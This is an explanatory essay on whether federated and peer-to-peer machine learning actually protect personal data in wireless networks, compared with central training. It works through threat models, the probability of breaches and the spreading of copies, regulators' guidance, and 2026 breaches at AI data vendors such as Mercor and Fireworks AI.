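# Central data processing as a single point of failure in machine learning, and whether decentralised training protects personal data in wireless networks

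## Where does personal data go when a model is trained?

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples, and many useful models need examples from people's private lives. Usually, an operator copies raw data from many users to its own systems and trains the model there, which is called central training. In decentralised training, the data holders keep their raw data, each train on their own share, and send out only the results. Writers on wireless networks often recommend decentralised training for security, because a break-in at a central store can expose everyone whose data it holds, and anyone with a receiver can record a radio signal. How good that advice is depends on what leaves the device, which route it takes, and who handles it on the way.

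Google's Gboard, a phone keyboard that suggests the next word, is the subject of *Applied Federated Learning* (2018). It had more than a billion installs by 2018 and has access to much of what its users type. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* that this includes passwords, web addresses and private messages. If a user types "see you at the clinic", the text contains both parts of a training example: "see you at the" is the input and "clinic" is the correct output. A model that predicts where the user will go next can work the same way, with the morning's locations as the input and the clinic's coordinates as the correct output.

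### Parameters and gradients

Inside the keyboard model is a fixed formula with a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters. At the start these numbers are more or less random and so are the suggestions. A second formula, the loss, measures how far a suggestion was from the word the user really typed. The gradient is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. Training moves every parameter a short way in the opposite direction:

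$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

Here $w$ is the list of parameters, $b$ is a small batch of examples, $\ell$ is the loss on that batch, $\nabla \ell$ is its gradient, and $\eta$ (the learning rate) sets the length of the step. After one such step, the model assigns a slightly higher probability to "clinic" after "see you at the". A usable keyboard needs many thousands of these steps. The three arrangements below use the same arithmetic but differ in which machine does it and what that machine must receive first.

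### Central training

A phone records a sentence and uploads it. The operator stores it with everyone else's sentences. A training program draws batches from this collection, computes gradients and adjusts the model's parameters. The finished model then goes to the phones.

In this arrangement, users must be willing to reveal their entire datasets to the server, according to *Wireless for Machine Learning* (Hellström, da Silva and colleagues, 2022). In the normal data-centre set-up, any computer in the cluster can read any part of the dataset, according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019). So the operator, staff with the right access and an intruder who gets that access can read the sentence about the clinic for as long as the copy exists.

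### Federated learning

McMahan and colleagues, all at Google, gave federated learning its name in 2016. The phones do the training and a server combines what they send. A typical round, in the account of Avent and colleagues, has five steps:

1. The server picks some phones, usually ones that are idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. Those phones download the current parameters and a training program.
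3. Each phone runs the program on its own stored text.
4. Each phone sends back a model update, meaning its gradients or its changed parameters, and the server combines the updates. It may drop phones that are slow to answer.
5. The server adjusts the shared model and starts again.

The standard rule for the combining step is federated averaging. If phone $k$ holds $n_k$ examples and ends the round with parameters $w_{t+1}^k$, and all $K$ phones together hold $n$ examples, the new shared model is

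$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Suppose two phones take part, one with 300 sentences and the other with 100. If a parameter ends up at 0.8 on the first phone and 0.4 on the second, the server weights each value by that phone's share of the sentences and sets the parameter to ¾ × 0.8 + ¼ × 0.4 = 0.7.

Whether a phone sends gradients or parameters makes little difference to secrecy. In the simplest version, each phone takes one gradient step from parameters the server sent it, so the server can recover the gradient by subtracting the old parameters from the new ones. In practice, a phone takes many steps before it reports. McMahan and colleagues designed the method this way because phones have slow uplinks and fast processors, and it needed 10 to 100 times fewer communication rounds than averaging single gradient steps. Avent and colleagues estimate that a large deployment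 uses 50 to 5,000 phones per round and takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days.

The sentence about the clinic stays on the phone, but the phone sends the server an update computed from it, and an attacker can sometimes rebuild part of the text from that update. Unless the system adds further cryptography, the server's operator can read each phone's individual update in every round. The owners of the other phones get only the combined model, and only in rounds they take part in. McMahan and colleagues acknowledged that users still have to place some trust in the server.

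### Peer-to-peer learning

Here there is no server to combine anything. Each phone exchanges updates with a few neighbours, and the pattern of links is the topology: a ring, a grid, a random web. The standard algorithm, D-PSGD (decentralised parallel stochastic gradient descent), comes from Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?*. One round on phone $i$ runs as follows, in the order that Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022), in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning*, use. The phone first takes a gradient step on a batch $b_i$ of its own text:

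$$w_i^{t+1/2} = w_i^t - \eta \nabla \ell(w_i^t; b_i)$$

It sends the result to its neighbours and receives theirs. Then it averages:

$$w_i^{t+1} = \sum_j W_{ij}\, w_j^{t+1/2}$$

The weight $W_{ij}$ is the influence of phone $j$ on phone $i$. It is zero where the two have no link, and the weights for each phone add up to one. In a ring with equal weights, a phone gives one third to its own result and one third to each neighbour's. (Lian and colleagues put the averaging before the gradient step, and note that swapping the two does no harm to their analysis.)

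In decentralised training, each phone has its own version of the model, and over many rounds the versions converge. Updates from distant phones arrive through other phones and are weakened on the way. In a chain of users analysed by Pasquini and colleagues, the fifth user's update reaches the first at 1/54 of its original strength. But a phone's direct neighbours receive its individual update in full, which only the server does in federated learning. They have to receive it because each phone acts as an aggregator, the party that combines updates.

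Some central authority may remain even here. Somebody has to choose the model, the learning rate and the software, and fix any faults. Avent and colleagues observe that participants would still need to trust whoever does this to some degree, unless they handle these tasks among themselves.

### Two meanings of "decentralised"

McMahan and colleagues called federated learning a "decentralized approach" because the training data stays spread across devices, although a server runs every round. Lian and colleagues used the word for an algorithm in which machines exchange messages without a central node, but their analysis allows every machine to read from one shared database, so the data can still be held centrally. They wanted faster training and tested the algorithm on clusters of up to 112 graphics processors.

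Later writers have not agreed on what counts as decentralised. Martínez Beltrán, Quiles Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *Decentralized Federated Learning*, divide federated learning into centralised and decentralised kinds, so the same keyboard system is called "decentralized" in one paper and "centralized" in another.

| Source | Name for training with a combining server | Name for training without one |
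|---|---|---|
| Lian and colleagues | centralized | decentralized |
| Avent and colleagues | federated learning | fully decentralized, or peer-to-peer, learning |
| Hellström and colleagues | centralized architecture | decentralized architecture |
| Martínez Beltrán and colleagues | centralized federated learning | decentralized federated learning |
| Pasquini and colleagues | federated learning | decentralized learning |

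Many disputes about security depend on whether training uses a central server. Raw data stays on the device in both federated and peer-to-peer learning, but only peer-to-peer learning can remove the central server as a target. Evidence that removing the server improves security therefore doesn't apply to a phone keyboard trained through Google's server. Martínez Beltrán and colleagues list better fault tolerance, less reliance on one trusted party and the lack of a bottleneck as benefits of decentralisation, and all three come from removing the server. *Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries* (2026) also says that removing the server makes the system more private and more resilient, but adds in the same sentence that every device is then exposed to its peers.

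The meaning of "federated learning" has started to change. Avent and colleagues' 2019 definition required that raw data stay with each client. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) proposed a new definition based on privacy principles and coordination by a service provider, which Google has since put into practice. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Gboard system in which phones now upload the training data itself, encrypted, instead of gradients. Google's servers then train the model inside trusted execution environments, which are hardware-isolated parts of a processor meant to keep data hidden even from the machine's operator. Google collected 17.8 million such uploads in about six days for one Japanese language model.

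This design sends the sentence about the clinic to the secure hardware, so in that respect it is closer to central training with added protection than to what McMahan and colleagues proposed. The protection may be good, but Avent and colleagues had already advised against this design in 2019. They preferred that phones send gradients to such hardware, because less information would leak if the hardware failed.

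### The path over the air

The phone sends data to the server through the mobile network, and the route is the same whether the phone is sending the sentence or an update. Bartock, Cichonski and colleagues (2026) trace this route in *5G Network Security Design Principles*, using a test network at NIST, the US standards agency. User data goes from the phone to the radio access network, then across connecting lines called backhaul to the operator's core network, and out to an outside data network such as the internet, where the server usually is.

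Whoever controls a phone can read everything on it. Anyone in range can record its radio signal, but the phone and the base station normally encrypt it. 3GPP, the body that writes the mobile standards, specifies that this encryption ends at the base station. According to *Security in 5G RAN and core deployments*, a white paper from the network equipment maker Ericsson, anyone who controls the base station can therefore read the traffic, unless the app has added its own encryption. When an operator splits a base station into several units, only the central unit holds readable data, and the radio unit on the mast handles encrypted data.

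Beyond the base station, the backhaul has separate protection, and many functions in the core again process user data unencrypted. Ericsson calls this arrangement hop-by-hop. An app that encrypts data all the way from the phone to its server prevents both the base station and the core from reading the content, so the server's operator is the first party able to read it. Mobile standards do not guarantee that apps do this.

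Research on wireless learning often places the aggregation server close to the phone. Hellström and colleagues, for example, assume that the server is the base station or a wi-fi access point. The base station is then the intended recipient of the model updates, so encryption between phone and server cannot hide them from it. *Differential Privacy as a Perk* (2025) reports that most existing work in its area treats the base station as the party to guard against. A result proved for that set-up does not automatically apply to a keyboard whose server is in a distant data centre, or vice versa.

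Peer-to-peer learning can bypass the network operator. Two phones within radio range exchange encrypted updates directly, and the receiving phone decrypts them, so no base station or core network carries the content. But two devices can be neighbours in the topology without being within radio range. If they are in different towns, their messages pass through a base station at each end and therefore through the operator's network.

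### Three kinds of attacker

An eavesdropper reads messages in transit but takes no part in the training. The eavesdropper may be a stranger with an antenna outside the clinic or someone tapping the backhaul.

A curious participant, usually called "honest-but-curious" in the literature, is a server or device that follows the protocol correctly while its owner tries to learn other people's data from what it receives. Some threat models merge this attacker with the eavesdropper. *Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Federated Learning via Explainable Adaptive Differential Privacy* (2025) arranges devices in a ring and assumes an adversary who reads every model passed round it, either as a member of the ring or by listening on the channel. Encryption makes the distinction matter, because it can shut out an eavesdropper, but a participant must be able to read the updates, or at least their sum, to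 do its job.

An active attacker departs from the protocol, for example by altering messages or sending false updates. *A Secure and Private Distributed Bayesian Federated Learning Design* (2026) models a wireless network with ordinary devices, curious ones, and "Byzantine" ones, which do no training and send randomised models to the other devices. Many privacy guarantees do not cover active attackers, and the guarantee for the ring of devices explicitly excludes them.

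The labels describe what someone does from a given position, so the same person's label can change with the system design. A network engineer who reads traffic at a base station is an eavesdropper if the base station only relays updates to Google, and a curious participant if it combines them. Avent and colleagues define the server's threat model by root access, "either by design or by compromising the device", so an intruder who takes over the aggregation server and only observes can read everything its rightful operator could.

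## What is the security argument for decentralised training?

Writers on wireless networks usually give the argument in a few sentences of an introduction and leave out some of its steps. In full, it runs as follows:

1. Central training gathers everyone's raw data in one place.
2. Anyone who breaks into that place can take all of it.
3. Eavesdroppers can intercept raw data that devices send over the air.
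4. In decentralised training, devices send model updates instead of raw data.
5. Model updates reveal little about the raw data.
6. Therefore decentralised training limits what hackers and eavesdroppers can learn. In the strong version, it guarantees protection against them.

Under central training, an eavesdropper or a hacker could get the sentence about the clinic, whereas under federated learning either would find only an update. This is an improvement only if premise 5 holds, because if an attacker could recover the sentence from the update, intercepting the update would be as useful as intercepting the sentence itself.

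The weak conclusion requires only that updates reveal less than the raw data would, but the strong one requires a limit on what an attacker can learn. Saying that updates reveal "little" does not set that limit.

### Who states which premise

Premise 1 is undisputed. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2020) write in *Distributed Machine Learning for Wireless Communication Networks* that central techniques require the training system to gather all the data, which brings a "risk of data leakage and privacy violation". They add that a server needs only certain characteristics of the data, such as gradients, rather than the data itself, which leads to premise 4. Their survey includes two systems that predict what mobile users will request, so that nearby nodes can store it in advance. In the central version, a content server collects data from every node, which Hu and colleagues consider prone to leaks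 of personal data. In the distributed version, the nodes train together without releasing individual users' data.

*FedWiLoc* (Roy, Hasan and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system for locating people indoors by wi-fi, states premise 2 most bluntly. It says that in a central design, an attacker who compromises one server gets every user's location and movements. Its example is an airport where passengers, service robots and security drones all send signals that reveal their positions. An intruder in the network could follow the passengers and learn the drones' patrol routes. *Trustworthy, Explainable, and Sustainable Decentralized Intelligence for 6G Networks* (Perin, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) says more cautiously that the failure or compromise of a data repository "may affect large portions of the system". It says the same of training platforms, aggregation servers and the registries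 that hold finished models.

Many writers use the phrase "single point of failure" to state premise 2, but they don't all mean a data breach. *Federated Learning for 6G* (Ben Driss, Sabir and colleagues, 2023) uses it to mean that a server fault disrupts the whole learning process, and lists privacy as a separate concern. In *Connectivity-Aware Client Selection in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026), the single point of failure is the aggregation server in federated learning, and the remedy is peer-to-peer training.

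*Blockchain-based Collaborated Federated Learning for Improved Security, Privacy and Reliability* (Afaq, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) states premise 3 most clearly. It describes private data from edge devices as "prone to theft during the transmission" and is most concerned about health devices and other small connected sensors. It also accepts that central training suits private environments in which the operator protects the whole link. *Federated Learning Inspired Fuzzy Systems* (2025) states that keeping the data on the device means there is "no risk during transmission", although the devices still upload their models.

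Writers often omit premise 5 and conclude that privacy is safe because the raw data stays where it is. *Wireless Network Intelligence at the Edge* (Park, Samarakoon and colleagues, 2018), an early example, calls learning on edge devices privacy-preserving because the cloud does not log the training data. Others qualify the premise. *Distributed Intelligence in Wireless Networks* (2022) says that distributed learning can prevent raw data from leaking directly, but that an attacker can still extract private information from intercepted gradients.

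### From "reduces" to "guarantees"

The argument's conclusion is worded in three ways, from weakest to strongest. "Reduces risk" means that decentralised training carries less risk than central training, but still some. "Preserves privacy" is ambiguous, because it can mean that raw data stays on the device or that nobody learns anything private. "Guarantees privacy" means that privacy is certain to be protected.

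Perin and colleagues write that decentralisation reduces dependency on central assets, provided that its designers allow for unreliable and only partly trusted participants. *Connectivity-Aware Client Selection in Decentralized Federated Learning* states that sending only updates "preserves privacy". *FedThief* (2025) makes the strongest claim, that federated learning offers "a strong inherent privacy guarantee" because raw data never leaves the device.

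The field does not seem to be settling on one view of whether federated learning protects privacy. *FedThief* and *Federated Learning: An approach with Hybrid Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) both date from September 2025 but differ, with the latter stating that keeping raw data on the device is "not a sufficient privacy guarantee". Two surveys from January 2026 also differ. *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026) states that federated learning "inherently supports privacy preservation", while *Multi-Modal Data-Enhanced Foundation Models for Prediction and Control in Wireless Networks* (2026) calls it "not a complete privacy solution".

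Strong and weak wording also occur within a single work:

| Source | Stronger wording | Weaker wording or admitted threat |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Edge learning is "privacy-preserving" | Devices can ensure privacy by perturbing what they send, possibly at the cost of accuracy |
| Hu and colleagues | Distributed learning "can effectively protect data privacy" | The server could "extract private information of the agent" |
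| Afaq and colleagues | Federated learning "preserves the privacy" of data on edge devices | An attacker on the link "could still modify the model exchange parameters" |
| Ben Driss and colleagues | Training "with privacy guarantees" | "an intruder still can learn the presence of a data point" |
| Roy and colleagues | "strong privacy guarantees throughout both training and inference" | The design "significantly raises the attack complexity" |

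Ben Driss and colleagues list "privacy-preserving" among the benefits of federated averaging and "privacy risks" among its drawbacks. They also write that federated learning lets medical institutions share their experience without sharing their data, "with a guarantee of privacy".

Hu and colleagues devote a chapter to attacks on distributed learning. A malicious server could manipulate the training or extract private information from the values that devices send it. Passive eavesdroppers could intercept the combined parameters when the server sends them back. An attacker could also poison the training data with false or mislabelled examples. As countermeasures, Hu and colleagues write that devices can add noise or send dummy parameters along with the real ones, and servers can use encryption that shows them only a sum. But they argue that distributed learning can effectively protect privacy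 because devices exchange little or no data, and later in the same list of lessons they call poisoning and leakage "two serious threats".

The security argument concerns only what attackers can learn, so it does not cover poisoning. But poisoning arises from the same feature the argument relies on, which is that the server cannot see the devices' data. The server therefore cannot reliably tell genuine updates from false ones, as *FedThief* also points out. *Security and Privacy in O-RAN for 6G* (2026), a review of mobile networks built from interchangeable parts, also describes poisoning as harder to see in federated learning. It adds that the usual defences against leakage and poisoning often reduce accuracy and require more computing time and communication, which is a drawback for networks that promise very short delays.

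### What the European regulators said in 2025

On 10 June 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, and the Spanish data protection agency published *TechDispatch on Federated Learning*. Reports in the *TechDispatch* series describe new technologies and make a first assessment of their effects on privacy. This one covers training with and without a central server, and includes a note that it does not represent an EDPS policy position.

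The regulators credit federated learning with five benefits over central training:

- Other parties receive model parameters instead of whole datasets, which fits the legal principle of data minimisation. The devices themselves still process as much personal data as before.
- The organisations responsible for the data can control access to it better, and so prevent unlawful reuse.
- They can train on sensitive data, such as medical records, without sharing it.
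- Consent is simpler to manage, because the data stays on the device and its owner can more easily check how others use it.
- Without a central store, it is "very unlikely" that a breach would affect all the personal data used in training.

The last of these is the counterpart of premise 2. The regulators qualify several of the others with "may", "potentially" or "ideally", and warn that federated learning does not solve every problem.

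They warn that attackers could "attack the weakest link and then compromise the whole system" unless protection covers every part of it. A federation has many devices to defend, each with its own model, and many transfers between them. An attacker can hack a local model on the device, or analyse it in transit or on arrival. People who own phones and watches generally lack the expertise and resources that an organisation can put into security. The warning is compatible with the fifth benefit because that benefit concerns only stored raw data, while the warning concerns the whole training system, including its models.

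The regulators also do not assume that updates are anonymous, which matters because EU data protection rules cover personal data but not anonymous data. They say personal data may appear in the training data on each device, in the updates, and in the finished models. They consider exchanging updates less risky than exchanging full datasets. They write that reconstructing training data from updates is complicated, works only for a fraction of the data, and in most cases may not be possible at all. But the odds depend on the set-up, so whoever is responsible for the data must assess at the design stage whether anyone could extract information about an individual from what the devices exchange. If so, the system needs safeguards. The regulators ask the same question about the finished model, which an attacker may be able to query for personal details.

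Data quality is also a problem. Errors and bias are harder to find because nobody can compare one device's records with another's, and an attacker can feed in false data or alter an update. The regulators suggest that the server look for statistical outliers among the updates. To keep data confidential, they recommend protecting the devices, the links and any central server. Options include secure aggregation, trusted execution environments and differential privacy. They also want ordinary security measures, since no privacy-enhancing technology is "a silver bullet".

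Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had used the same phrase in a guest post, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024). The post asks organisations to consider an attacker who observes gradients, watches the model change over time, sees a single device's update, or manipulates the model. If they find that updates may expose identifiable people, they should combine federated learning with other protections.

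### What a guarantee would have to specify

Sweeping promises also appear outside wireless research. NIST gives the example of a software vendor who promises that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in a database. To help organisations assess such promises, NIST published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025).

A claim of protection amounts to a guarantee only if it specifies:

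- what it protects, for example the text of a message, a person's location, or the fact that someone's data was in the training set;
- against whom, for example an eavesdropper, a curious server, or an active attacker who controls some of the devices;
- under which assumptions, for example that the encryption is sound, that the server follows the protocol, or that no more than a certain number of devices collude.

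Anyone claiming a security guarantee must also show that the protection follows from the assumptions. If the keyboard app encrypts its updates all the way to the server, its makers can guarantee that an eavesdropper cannot read them, assuming that the encryption is sound and that only the phone and the server hold the keys. That guarantee does not cover a server that inspects the updates, because it can decrypt all of them. By contrast, "raw data never leaves the device" states only where the data is, without specifying an attacker or limiting what an update reveals.

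*SoK: Data Minimization in Machine Learning* (2025) similarly describes federated learning alone as giving "an intuitive protection", which a curious collector can get round. Designers often add secure computation and differential privacy to get provable guarantees against specified adversaries.

A privacy guarantee can allow for failure if it specifies the probability of failure. *Differentially-Private Decentralized Learning in Heterogeneous Multicast Networks* (2025), which studies devices that exchange updates by radio, defines its guarantee with two numbers, ε and δ. Smaller values of ε mean stronger privacy, while δ allows for a small probability that the protection fails.

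Roy and colleagues meet part of this standard. They want to protect users' locations from outsiders who compromise wi-fi access points or intercept traffic, and from curious network operators. Each access point turns its signal measurement into a list of 64 numbers and sends the list to the user's device, where a program called a decoder works out the location. The protection depends on the assumption that the attacker does not have the decoder. But they give no proof that the numbers are useless without the decoder, and their experiments measure how accurately the system locates a device, not how well it resists an attack.

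According to Daly and colleagues, Google's new Gboard system keeps the uploaded text secret and uses differential privacy to limit what the released models reveal about it. The protection is meant to hold even against the training operator, because the secure hardware releases only the results of approved programs. Before uploading anything, phones check that a public log lists those programs, and outsiders can inspect the code. These protections depend on the hardware keeping data secret, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that the current generation has known security limitations.

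## In what sense is a central data store a single point of failure?

To an engineer, a single point of failure is a part with no backup, whose failure is enough to stop the whole system. Premise 2 applies the term to theft, where nothing has to stop. An intruder can copy every sentence in a store while the keyboard goes on making suggestions. Some writers also use the term for tampering. These uses match the three properties that security specialists try to protect:

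- Availability fails when the service stops. If the only server with everyone's sentences loses power, training halts until it comes back.
- Confidentiality fails when someone reads data they have no right to see, such as the sentence about the clinic.
- Integrity fails when someone alters the data or the model. An intruder who edits the stored examples could teach the keyboard to suggest a fraudster's web address to people typing the name of their bank.

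A component can be a single point of failure in one respect but not another. The server in federated learning can halt a training round or corrupt the shared model, but an intruder there finds no raw text. Ben Driss and colleagues use "single point of failure" for a loss of availability, whereas Roy and colleagues' airport example and premise 2 concern confidentiality. Evidence that training can continue without a server therefore does not support premise 2.

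Whether a data store is a single point of failure also depends on whose data is at risk. If a million users supply training data, a thief who unlocks one phone gets about a millionth of it, but that may be everything the phone's owner typed. For the owner, the phone is a single point of failure whether the operator trains its model centrally or on users' devices.

### What backup copies do

The usual remedy for a single point of failure is a spare. Suppose an operator keeps $n$ copies of its data in separate places. Each copy has a chance $q$ of being out of service at a given moment and a chance $p$ of a breach in a given year, and what happens to one copy does not affect the others. The service stops only if all the copies are down together, but the data leaks if an intruder reaches any one of them:

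$$P(\text{service stops}) = q^n \qquad\qquad P(\text{data leaks}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a service that keeps one copy of its data has a 2% chance of being down and a 2% yearly chance of a leak, keeping three copies lowers the chance of being down to 1 in 125,000 but raises the yearly chance of a leak to 5.9%.

The second formula covers any copy, whatever its purpose. An operator may give one copy to an outside company for analysis and another to its own engineers for testing, and each gives attackers another target. Encrypting a backup and storing the key elsewhere lowers the risk from that copy.

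Copies only partly protect the integrity of the data. An old copy lets the operator undo tampering if someone notices it while a clean copy still exists, but a mirror that updates every few seconds soon contains the altered examples too. Restoring the data does not repair a model that has already learned from the altered examples, so the operator has to retrain it or return to an earlier version of the model.

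### One store or a million phones

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. A million people each have one record. In one arrangement, all the records are in a central store with a 2% chance of a breach each year, and a breach exposes every record. In the other, each record is only on its owner's phone, and each phone has an independent 2% chance of a breach each year.

On average, attackers get 20,000 records a year in both arrangements, which is 2% of a million. Each user's risk is also the same in both, at 2% in a year or about 18% over ten years. But the losses are spread differently over the years. With the central store, 98 years in 100 pass without a loss, and in each of the other two, attackers take all million records. With the phones, attackers take close to 20,000 records every year. The chance that they take none is about $10^{-8774}$, and the chance that they take all of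 them is even smaller.

The standard deviation, which measures how far a year typically strays from the average, expresses the difference in one number. For $N$ records it is

$$\sigma_{\text{store}} = N\sqrt{p(1-p)} = 140{,}000 \qquad\qquad \sigma_{\text{phones}} = \sqrt{N p(1-p)} = 140$$

So decentralisation in this example replaces a small chance of a very large loss with frequent small losses, without reducing the average loss.

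Whether that is an improvement depends on what makes a breach harmful. If only the number of people affected matters, the two arrangements are equally bad. Losing everything at once is worse if a million victims need help in the same week, or if a complete dataset is worth more to a criminal than its parts, for instance because it shows who was in the same place as whom. But scattered losses may go unnoticed. A company that finds an intruder in its store can warn its customers, and often has to by law, while a user whose phone leaks data may never find out.

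### The phone keeps its copy

One objection to this comparison is that a company with a security team may protect its store far better than most people protect their phones. The European regulators' remark about owners' lack of expertise also suggests this. If the store's yearly risk were 0.5% and each phone's 2%, the average loss would be 5,000 records with the store and 20,000 with the phones, and central training would look much safer.

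But central training seldom removes the data from the phone. The user who typed "see you at the clinic" still has the message after the keyboard uploads it. An attacker can then get the sentence from either place, and it stays secret only if both hold. Where $p_d$ is the phone's chance of a breach and $p_c$ the central store's, and the two are independent, the chance of exposure is

$$1 - (1 - p_d)(1 - p_c)$$

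With both risks at 2%, this comes to 1 − 0.98 × 0.98 = 3.96%, against 2% if the sentence is only on the phone. The average loss is 39,600 records a year instead of 20,000. Even the well-defended store, with a risk of 0.5%, raises each record's chance from 2% to 2.49%. The result is never less than $p_d$, so the case for leaving raw data where it is holds even if phones are less safe than data centres, as long as the phone would have held the data anyway.

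Sometimes the device that collects the data, such as a phone, would not otherwise keep it. A small sensor, for example, may upload each reading and then erase it, so local training would force it to keep readings for longer. The first comparison applies in such cases, and a good central store may be safer. In other cases the operator also needs the central copy for something other than training, such as billing or checking identities. Moving the training to the devices then leaves the risk at 3.96%.

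These figures cover only raw data. If an attacker can rebuild a sentence from a model update, the formula needs another term for each recipient of that update.

### When every device has the same flaw

The chance of total loss is negligible only if the phones fail independently, and real phones don't. Millions run the same version of the same operating system and the same keyboard app. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone exploits a flaw present in every phone, and that the remaining risk is independent and just large enough to keep each phone's total at 2%. The average loss is still 20,000 records, but the chance of losing all million is now 1%, half that of the central store.

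A much weaker link between the phones also matters. If $\rho$ is the correlation between breaches of any two phones (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always fail together), the standard deviation becomes

$$\sigma = \sqrt{N p (1-p)\,\bigl[1 + (N-1)\rho\bigr]}$$

With a million phones, a correlation of just 0.01 raises it from 140 to 14,000.

| Where the million records are | Each record's yearly risk | Average yearly loss | Chance of losing all | Chance of losing none |
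|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central store only | 2% | 20,000 | 2% | 98% |
| Phones only, independent | 2% | 20,000 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Independent phones and a central store | 3.96% | 39,600 | 2% | almost 0 |
| Phones only, with a shared flaw | 2% | 20,000 | 1% | almost 0 |
| Phones with a shared flaw and a central store | 3.96% | 39,600 | 2.98% | almost 0 |

The European regulators' statement that a single breach is "very unlikely" to affect all the training data fits the second row. It fits the fourth row less well, but even in that row, adding a central store makes total loss about three times as likely.

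Shared software flaws have caused simultaneous breaches at organisations that each kept their own data. In 2023 the criminal group Cl0p used a flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit to break into hundreds of organisations. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, puts the number of people affected at nearly 100 million, across government agencies, banks and health care providers. Spreading the data over hundreds of holders did not prevent the breaches, because all of them ran the same software. The breached machines were servers, not phones, so the case shows only that the assumption that data holders fail independently can be wrong on a very large scale.

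### A breach at a supplier of training data

The most direct evidence for premise 2 would be a confirmed breach at a company that holds people's data to train models, and a breach at Mercor comes close. Mercor recruits specialists in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In spring 2026 it confirmed the breach and told Nolan that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by an attack on LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. The hacking group TeamPCP had hidden code in the library to collect passwords and access keys. The library's maintainers removed the code within hours of its discovery, but developers typically download LiteLLM millions of times a day.

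What the intruders took from Mercor is less certain. Another group, Lapsus$, claimed to have up to four terabytes, including source code and database records, though The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the group had claimed hundreds of gigabytes. Lapsus$ published samples that appeared to include internal messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor did not respond to questions about these claims. Bindley (2026) reported in *USA: AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors' data handling* that at least seven class actions followed. The contractors allege that the breach exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of their computers.

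Reports that the intruders also got datasets belonging to Mercor's customers were still unconfirmed in April. If the contractors are right, the people harmed were those who make training data, and Mercor collected at least some of the material, such as the job interviews, while hiring them. Federated learning would not have prevented Mercor from having that material, since an employer that interviews people by video has the recordings whether or not it trains a model on them.

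### One vendor with many companies' data

Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers, suffered two break-ins in October 2026. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reconstructs the sequence from the companies' own notices. On 6 October, Fireworks found someone using its internal credentials. It first reported that the intruder had reached access keys that some customers stored with it, but that it had no evidence of access to their datasets or training data. On 9 November, it reported that the intruder had also reached datasets and the weights of unfinished models for a limited set of accounts.

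The second break-in, on 24 October, came through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks's research machines. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, cites a person familiar with the matter who said the hackers took tens of thousands of files, some with customer data. Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026) lists invoices, payment history and datasets among the material they accessed.

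Three customers have described the consequences:

- Uber had given Fireworks access to a cloud storage area containing drivers' licence data. On 7 October an intruder read it with Fireworks's own valid credentials, so Uber's alerts did not go off. Uber is notifying close to 150,000 drivers, according to Slashdot's *Uber Says Hackers Stole Info On Nearly 150K Driver's Licenses* (2026).
- Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, lost transcripts of customers' chats with its AI assistant. In Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), the company puts the damage at under 1% of its workspaces. In most of those, the chats had no label showing who wrote them.
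- Cursor, which makes a code editor, had issued Fireworks a key to a store of records from its coding agents. Those records contained further credentials, and David traces from them to a tampered software extension that Cursor's marketplace served for about 11 hours on 29 October.

In Cursor's case, a failure of confidentiality led to a failure of integrity. Notion also lost some availability because it switched off the feature that had used the transcripts. David cautions that nobody has confirmed that a single intrusion caused all three cases.

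It is unclear whether any of this was training data. One would expect to find datasets and half-finished models around a training job, but Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) notes that Fireworks found no impact on its product for training models. Notion used the transcripts to sort chats by type, so that customers could see how they were using AI. Uber's purpose is unknown. The incident does illustrate the formula for extra copies. When Uber and Notion shared their data with a vendor, each added a place from which an attacker could take it, and both then lost data there.

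The losses at Fireworks were also partial, because the intruders reached datasets in only a limited set of accounts. Under Premise 2, whoever breaks in can take everything. A store with internal divisions behaves more like several smaller stores than like the single store in the example.

Early counts in this case were too low. On 2 November Fireworks told Notion about the theft of a small data set, which turned out to be artificial test data. It did not confirm the final set, which included real customers' chats, until six days later. Bot Mutiny could at first count only 7,870 Uber drivers, from notices in three American states.

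### Stores that nobody had to break into

Some central stores expose data without an attack. In October 2026, researchers at the news site Cybernews found 17.6 million files (22.72 terabytes) in a storage area that anyone on the internet could open. It belonged to 302.ai, a service that passes users' requests on to other companies' AI models. Most of the volume was images, video and sound. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026), the storage area also held more than 144,000 chat logs, some with dates of birth, contact details and home addresses.

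The researchers thought the most likely cause was an accident. 302.ai took the files offline after the researchers contacted it. They found no evidence that anyone malicious had opened or downloaded the files, though this does not prove that nobody did. The logs recorded people's use of a service, and Cybernews did not report that 302.ai planned to train models on them.

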